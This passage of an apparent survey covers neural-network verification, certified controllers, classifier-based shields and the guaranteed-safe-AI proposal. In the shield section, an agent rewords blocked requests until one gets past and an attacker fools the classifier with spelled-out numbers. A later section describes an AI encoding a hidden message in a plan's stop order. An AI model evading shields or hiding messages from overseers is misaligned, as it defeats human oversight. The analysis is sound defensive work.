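| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

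The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the task, since a network with the same architecture loses only 1.2 percentage points on EMNIST-ByClass. CIFAR-10 inputs have large values compared with ε, so the rounding errors are large compared with the margin the check needs. Each check took between 2 and 16 milliseconds, after a one-off calculation of up to about three minutes per network. The method certified nothing with 16-bit numbers.

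Murray also searched for false certificates from an earlier certifier, which was formally verified but assumed that the network computes with real numbers. For three ordinarily trained networks, the search found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the usual distances. When an adversary could choose the weights, 24 of 9,549 certified digit images had a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same was true for 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of the certificates on the other two networks. Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false.

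The proof assistant Rocq has checked Murray's theorems, but not the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that apply them. The evidence that the program is correct consists of an audit and a comparison of its outputs with those of the earlier verified certifier.

### Bugs in verifiers

In the 2026 verifier competition, Ladner and colleagues counted wrong or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 tools. More such answers may have gone unnoticed, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer. They notice a false "verified" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

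Rounding complicates this test too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only when its limits were slightly relaxed. Some properties hold under the exact limits but fail under the relaxed ones, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must break the property under the exact limits before it can prove another tool wrong.

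*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tests five verifiers on networks for which the correct answer can be proved without a verifier. In one design, the first layers map every input in the region to the same point, so the output is constant however large the rest of the network is. The property holds in all 225 of the main test problems, yet several verifiers reported violations, often because of numerical tolerances. A separate set of problems, in which the property fails, exposed a more dangerous bug that made a popular verifier mishandle output conditions joined by "or" and declare some of these networks robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

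### Proofs that a simpler program can check

Engineers don't have to trust a large verifier if it outputs a proof that a much smaller program can check. A counterexample is enough to prove a "falsified" result, since anyone can run the network on it, but the proof of a "verified" result has to rule out every possible counterexample. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a proof as a tree, in which each branching point splits the problem into cases and each end point is a case that the verifier has shown to be impossible.

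Take the earlier network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with *x* between 0 and 1, and the property that *y* stays below 0.6. A counterexample would need y ≥ 0.6, and the proof has two cases:

1. If x ≤ 0.5, then y = x, so *x* would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.5.
2. If x ≥ 0.5, then y = 0.5, so 0.5 would have to be at least 0.6.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole range and that both are impossible. For a larger network, each end point comes with a list of multipliers. The checker multiplies the constraints by these numbers and adds the results, which leaves only an impossible statement such as 0.6 ≤ 0.5. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the multipliers as fractions, so the checker can use exact arithmetic. This removes rounding from the check, but an allowance is still needed for rounding in the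 network.

According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), proofs take up a lot of memory, and the verifier has to switch off some of its optimisations to produce them. The paper proposes a proof in two parts. One part shows that a simpler network has the property, and the other shows that the result carries over to the original. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

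Translating a network from one tool's format to another can also introduce errors. *TorchLean* (2026) defines the network inside the proof assistant Lean and uses this one definition both to run the network and to check its bounds.

### A certified drug-dosing controller

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) certifies a neural network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, so its concentration in the blood must never exceed a limit *C*. Every 12 hours the network chooses a dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

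The proof treats the body as a single volume that absorbs and clears the drug at fixed rates. A dose *f* then raises the concentration by at most *mf*, where *m* depends only on the volume and the two rates. The network has to satisfy

c + m·f(c) ≤ C

for every concentration *c* from 0 to *C*. The rest is induction. When a new dose is due, the earlier doses have passed their peak, so the drug they left behind can only decrease. The new dose adds at most C − c, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, however many doses follow.

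The verifier Marabou checks the inequality for the network, and Rocq checks the induction. A tool called Vehicle translates a single specification for both. The result has no time limit, but several things remain on trust:

- Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, without a proof. A bug in Marabou or in the translation could therefore invalidate the theorem.
- The single-volume model is a simplification, and someone has to supply the right constants for each patient.
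- The network's inputs must stay in the verified ranges. The temperature range, for example, ends at 40 °C.

To prove that a value is at most *C*, the verifier searches for a case where it is strictly greater, but Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities. Sirman and colleagues therefore verified a slightly different property. The network's dose is always above zero, and when the concentration is within 1 per cent of the limit, the dose only has to be below a small number ε. Any positive dose would be too much at the limit itself, so the proof also assumes that the device gives no drug when the network's output is below ε.

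The theorem also ignores any drug already in the blood at the start, although a patient may start with any concentration up to *C*. It adds up only the drug from the doses given, so the true total could exceed *C* without contradicting the theorem. The same induction should work with the initial drug included, since its concentration only falls, but the published statement leaves it out.

### Certificates proposed by a language model

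In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose Lyapunov and barrier functions, and a controller if the system needs one. Their program turns the certificate's conditions into separate statements and sends each to a group of solvers or to Lean. When a statement goes to Lean, the language model writes the proof and Lean checks it. The language model cannot change the statement, leave gaps in the proof or add axioms.

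One of their examples has two state variables. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed the barrier function h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. This gave four statements to prove:

1. The controller's commands stay within their limits.
2. *h* is zero or positive at every starting state.
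3. *h* is negative everywhere in the forbidden disc.
4. *h* increases at every point of the circle.

Solvers proved the first three. The fourth contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. Lean rejected two proofs and accepted a third, which shows that *h* increases at a rate of at least 0.3.

LLM2Cert certified 81 of 105 systems. Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier methods, which together could handle 51 of the systems and certified 19. LLM2Cert certified 40 of those 51. Only 11 of the earlier methods' 19 certificates satisfied the exact conditions. Some earlier methods leave out states near the equilibrium or accept a small numerical tolerance, so they prove a slightly different statement.

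Lean has checked the theorems showing that the conditions imply safety or stability. But it checked only 43 of the 296 statements behind the 81 certificates. The other 253 depend on a solver's answer that no counterexample exists, without a separately checked proof. In 52 of the 81 systems, all the conditions depend on such answers. The method also does not check the equations or the safe set.

### Checks that are learned classifiers

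Some conditions cannot be checked with a formula. A program can add up an agent's payments and compare the total with a cap, but it needs a trained classifier to judge whether an email contains personal data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses shields that depend on such classifiers. The classifier scores each proposed action, and the shield blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the shield lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks.

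The safety claim has to include both the classifier's miss rate and its false-alarm rate. Suppose 1 per cent of the cart's commands would endanger a person, and a camera classifier has a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. Of 10,000 commands, on average 100 are dangerous and five of these get through, while the shield blocks 198 harmless ones. The chance that a given command is dangerous and gets through is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. Over 1,000 commands, the union bound gives only an upper limit of 50 per cent on the chance of at least one such failure.

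Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Ray shows that the information available to the classifier sets the lowest possible false-alarm rate for each miss rate. Combining several classifiers that use the same information cannot reduce the rate below this limit, but adding a sensor may.

Like the earlier alarm calibrated on recorded failures, a conformal threshold limits the miss rate only for violations exchangeable with the recorded ones. Blocking a request can break this assumption, because the agent may reword it and try again. If each new version had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of ten would get through about 40 per cent of the time. Ray proves that error rates measured without the shield may not be enough to predict how the agent and the shield behave together.

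Inputs chosen to fool the classifier are a greater problem. A miss rate of 5 per cent is an average over ordinary violations. Suppose the classifier misses five of 100 recorded violations, and all five are emails that give phone numbers in words instead of digits. An attacker who discovers this can write every number in words, and the classifier will then miss nearly all of the attacker's emails, even though the 5 per cent figure was correct for the recorded ones.

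If there is a limit on how far an attacker can lower the score, the designers can lower the threshold by the same amount. For example, if no rewording can lower the score by more than 0.2, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 keeps the miss rate at or below its old value but causes more false alarms. The 0.2 limit is another premise that someone has to justify. A Lipschitz constant with a rounding allowance can provide such a limit for small changes to a camera image, but not for all the ways of rewording an email.

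## Guaranteed safe AI: the proposal to certify advanced systems through a world model

Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to require safety certificates for advanced AI systems, including ones whose inner workings nobody understands. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in such systems, because testers can miss serious failures. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had spent months on it.

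### Three parts and their levels

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification in the world model.

The specification φ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π and a world model *m*. The verifier computes or bounds φ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. For the cart, φ could be the probability of a collision in one run, with a permitted maximum of 1 per cent. If the verifier can only show that the probability is at most 3 per cent, the cart does not qualify, even if the true probability is 0.5 per cent.

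For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions, so it can express two kinds of uncertainty. If the designers know that one floor in a hundred is wet, they can enter that probability. If they know only that a wet floor allows a deceleration between 1.8 and 2.5 m/s², they enter the range, and the verifier has to cover every value in it. This second kind, uncertainty without probabilities, is called Knightian. The model must also include every future effect that matters to the specification.

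Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
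| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for failing inputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by humans | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
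| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive safety | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite search leaves uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for humans to check |

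Under the guaranteed safe AI proposal, only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 are strong enough. On the proposal's scales, the cart's neural network is a level 1 world model, "the distance stays above zero" is a level 3 specification, and alpha-beta-CROWN is a level 9 verifier. The strong verifier cannot make up for the weak world model, because the bound it proves holds only inside that model. One way to improve the world model is to have a language model write it as a program that experts can read and audit.

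### A composite claim for the cart

A claim about the real cart has to combine several premises. Suppose calibration shows that the prediction error exceeds 30 centimetres in at most 5 per cent of runs, and sensor tests show that the measured distance is off by more than 5 centimetres in at most 1 per cent. If a sensor error shifts every predicted distance by the same amount, the shield needs a margin of 35 centimetres. This margin can fail only if at least one of the two bounds fails, so the union bound gives

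P(margin fails) ≤ 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06.

The designers can then claim that the cart stays clear of the wall in at least 94 per cent of runs, on these conditions:

- Every command to the motor and brakes passes through the shield.
- The safe set describes the real harm, including a load that sticks out.
- The shield's program is correct, and its backup controller can always stop the cart in time.
- New runs resemble those in which the designers measured the two bounds.

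Nobody has measured a probability for any of these conditions. The shield's records could not be used to estimate the probability of complete mediation, because a bypass leaves no trace in them. The claim therefore has to remain conditional on these conditions, and if any of them is false, the calculation no longer supports any figure.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1 per cent and 100 steps, this bound is 37 per cent. The formula assumes that the limit ε still holds at each step when all earlier predictions were right. If every 100-step run contains exactly one wrong prediction, at a uniformly random step, each step is wrong with probability 1 per cent but no run is free of errors, so the formula does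 not apply. The union bound, 1 − nε, does not need this assumption, and here it gives zero.

### When two layers share an error

When all the premises have to hold, their independence barely raises the guarantee. For the cart's two bounds, it would raise it from 94 to 94.05 per cent.

Independence matters much more when harm occurs only if two layers of protection both fail. If each layer fails in 5 per cent of runs and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.25 per cent. Without independence, both could fail in up to 5 per cent of runs. Dalrymple and colleagues state the independence condition when they suggest multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts, such as cameras and radar.

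A planner and a shield that use the same learned model are far from independent. If the model overestimates the clearance on a wet patch, the planner may choose a dangerous command, which the shield then allows because of the same error. A shield that catches 95 per cent of randomly chosen dangerous commands may therefore catch almost none of those the planner selects.

Two layers that share only some causes of failure can still fail together far more often than the product of their failure rates. Suppose the floor is wet in 4 per cent of runs and both layers fail in all of them, while in dry runs each layer fails independently about 1 per cent of the time. Each layer then fails in about 5 per cent of all runs. Both fail together in about 4 per cent, which is 16 times the 0.25 per cent obtained by multiplying their failure rates.

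Using two separate networks may not solve this. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and representations can make components fail together, and in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, several networks agreed on wrong predictions. A check based on different information, such as a wheel-slip sensor, is more likely to catch the planner's errors. The designers can also measure how often both layers fail in the same run. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this happens in at most 0.25 per cent of runs, they need 1,197 independent runs without a joint failure.

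### Objection: the world is too complex to model

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and cannot guarantee what happens in the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, but their proof did not cover the landing itself or the possibility of a defective transistor. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

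Dickson also criticises the idea of verifying that a DNA sequence is harmless. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a conservative model doesn't have to be exact. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. Researchers could check each viral protein against each protein on the cell's surface, using only a tiny patch of membrane. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

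This reduces the modelling problem considerably, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses gene editing to insert a sequence directly into human DNA. A conservative model covers only the mechanisms and ranges that its designers include. Similarly, a range of 1.8 to 2.5 m/s² for the cart's braking does not cover an oily floor, where the brakes slow it by only 1.2 m/s².

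A narrower task may avoid the biology altogether. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, suggests in a comment on Ammann's reply that a DNA synthesiser should make only sequences on an approved list. A verifier can then prove that the machine makes only those sequences, while a biosafety board decides which ones to approve.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest modelling human behaviour conservatively, by giving each person a set of possible behaviours and verifying the system for all of them. For instance, the cart's designers might assume that a person can walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s. A cart moving at 2 m/s on a dry floor takes 0.8 seconds and 0.8 metres to stop, and in that time the person can walk 1.2 metres towards it. To leave ten centimetres of clearance, the cart has to start braking when the person is at least 2.1 metres away. The specification can rule out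 only collisions with a moving cart, because a person can still walk into a stationary one.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict only one route to harm, while a certificate has to cover all of them.

Ammann considers the approach suitable for areas with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. In a comment there, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates point to narrow domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but to advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann answers that certified infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do. That would be a real benefit, but the AI itself would still be uncertified.

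### Objection: harm is too vague to specify

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a causal definition of harm as a starting point. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level, and some alternative event would have led to a better one. If the cart brakes so hard that its load breaks, the braking caused harm if gentler braking would have saved the load, but not if the only alternative was to hit a worker. Someone has to choose the default, the value of each outcome and the alternatives, and Dalrymple and colleagues call doing this in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

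Simple substitutes for harm are easier to measure, but a capable optimiser may find plans that satisfy the substitute and still hurt people. The usual reply is to certify limited properties instead, such as that nobody can log in to a system without the right credentials. Ammann also proposes specifying which states a system may enter, without trying to capture everything people value.

A limited specification may not rule out manipulation. An AI might propose a delivery plan that meets every written requirement but encodes a hidden message in the order of the stops. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,023 plans are acceptable, the AI has 1,024 options, including declining, and its choice can convey ten bits. Most practical problems have many acceptable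 solutions, so designers may have to settle for limiting this information rather than eliminating it.

### Objection: proofs take too much work

Formal verification used to require a lot of specialist labour. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis (2026) cites a US military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But the effort these proofs took grew steeply with the size of the system.

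AI has changed this. Language models now write machine-checked proofs, including some of the proofs for LLM2Cert's barrier functions. And if an AI attaches a proof to each action it proposes, as agents do in the Airlock design, no one has to verify the AI itself.

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. For the cart, an AI can prove that a 35-centimetre margin is enough if both error bounds hold, but the 5 per cent and 1 per cent still have to come from measurements.

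### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, first directed by Dalrymple, is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to combine scientific world models with proofs to build a "gatekeeper" that checks other AI agents. In 2025, nine teams began work on quantitative safety guarantees for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

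ARIA has since cancelled a project to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million went to software tools for formal modelling and proof. ARIA also dropped a planned second funding round for physical applications.

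The revised thesis, published in May 2026 under the new director, Ammann, focuses on these tools and on cybersecurity. It also describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with total funding of £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

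The results ARIA describes for physical applications are still preparatory. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems.

ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and cybersecurity is urgent, so the change is not evidence that physical certificates failed. It does move the work to an area where modelling is easier, since a programming language can define exactly what a program does but nobody has exact equations for every warehouse floor.

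### Impossibility theorems about general checkers

Two papers from 2026 prove limits on what any checker can do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether to let it run. One rule is that the program must never perform a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe.

The proof uses programs of the form "run this computation, then open the safe". Such a program obeys the rule if and only if the computation never stops. A checker that could certify every program that obeys the rule, and none that breaks it, could therefore identify every computation that never stops. The undecidability of Turing's halting problem rules this out. Violations are easier to confirm, because one can run the program until it opens the safe.

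A time limit makes the question decidable, but for some programs, an always-correct checker needs about as much time as running the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from specially constructed programs, not typical ones.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove similar results for AI agents that can run programs. For any algorithm that predicts whether agents are safe, they construct an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and does the opposite of the prediction. If memory and running time are finite, safety becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, which means that all known general methods take exponential time in the worst case. They also show that individually safe agents can be unsafe together.

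These theorems concern checkers that must answer correctly for every program or agent. But people need a certificate only for the system they want to use, and a checker may reject anything it cannot prove safe. Designers can also build a system to make the proof manageable. The cart's neural controller, for example, performs a fixed number of calculations at each step, so nobody has to solve the halting problem to know it will produce a command. Pérez-Acle likewise notes that a gatekeeper can work with a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse.

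A runtime shield avoids the prediction problem in another way. If a gate blocks every attempt to open the safe, the safe stays closed whether or not the computation stops. Shielding is harder when the action is a request to run an arbitrary program, because no filter can block all the dangerous programs and only those. The designers can still confine the program so that its effects pass through a check, or admit only programs that come with a proof of safety.

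Finite models are also still an option, but their size can become a problem. In Baheri and Wei's shield, each yes-or-no fact can double the number of abstract states, so 10 facts can give up to 1,024 states and 30 can give more than a billion.
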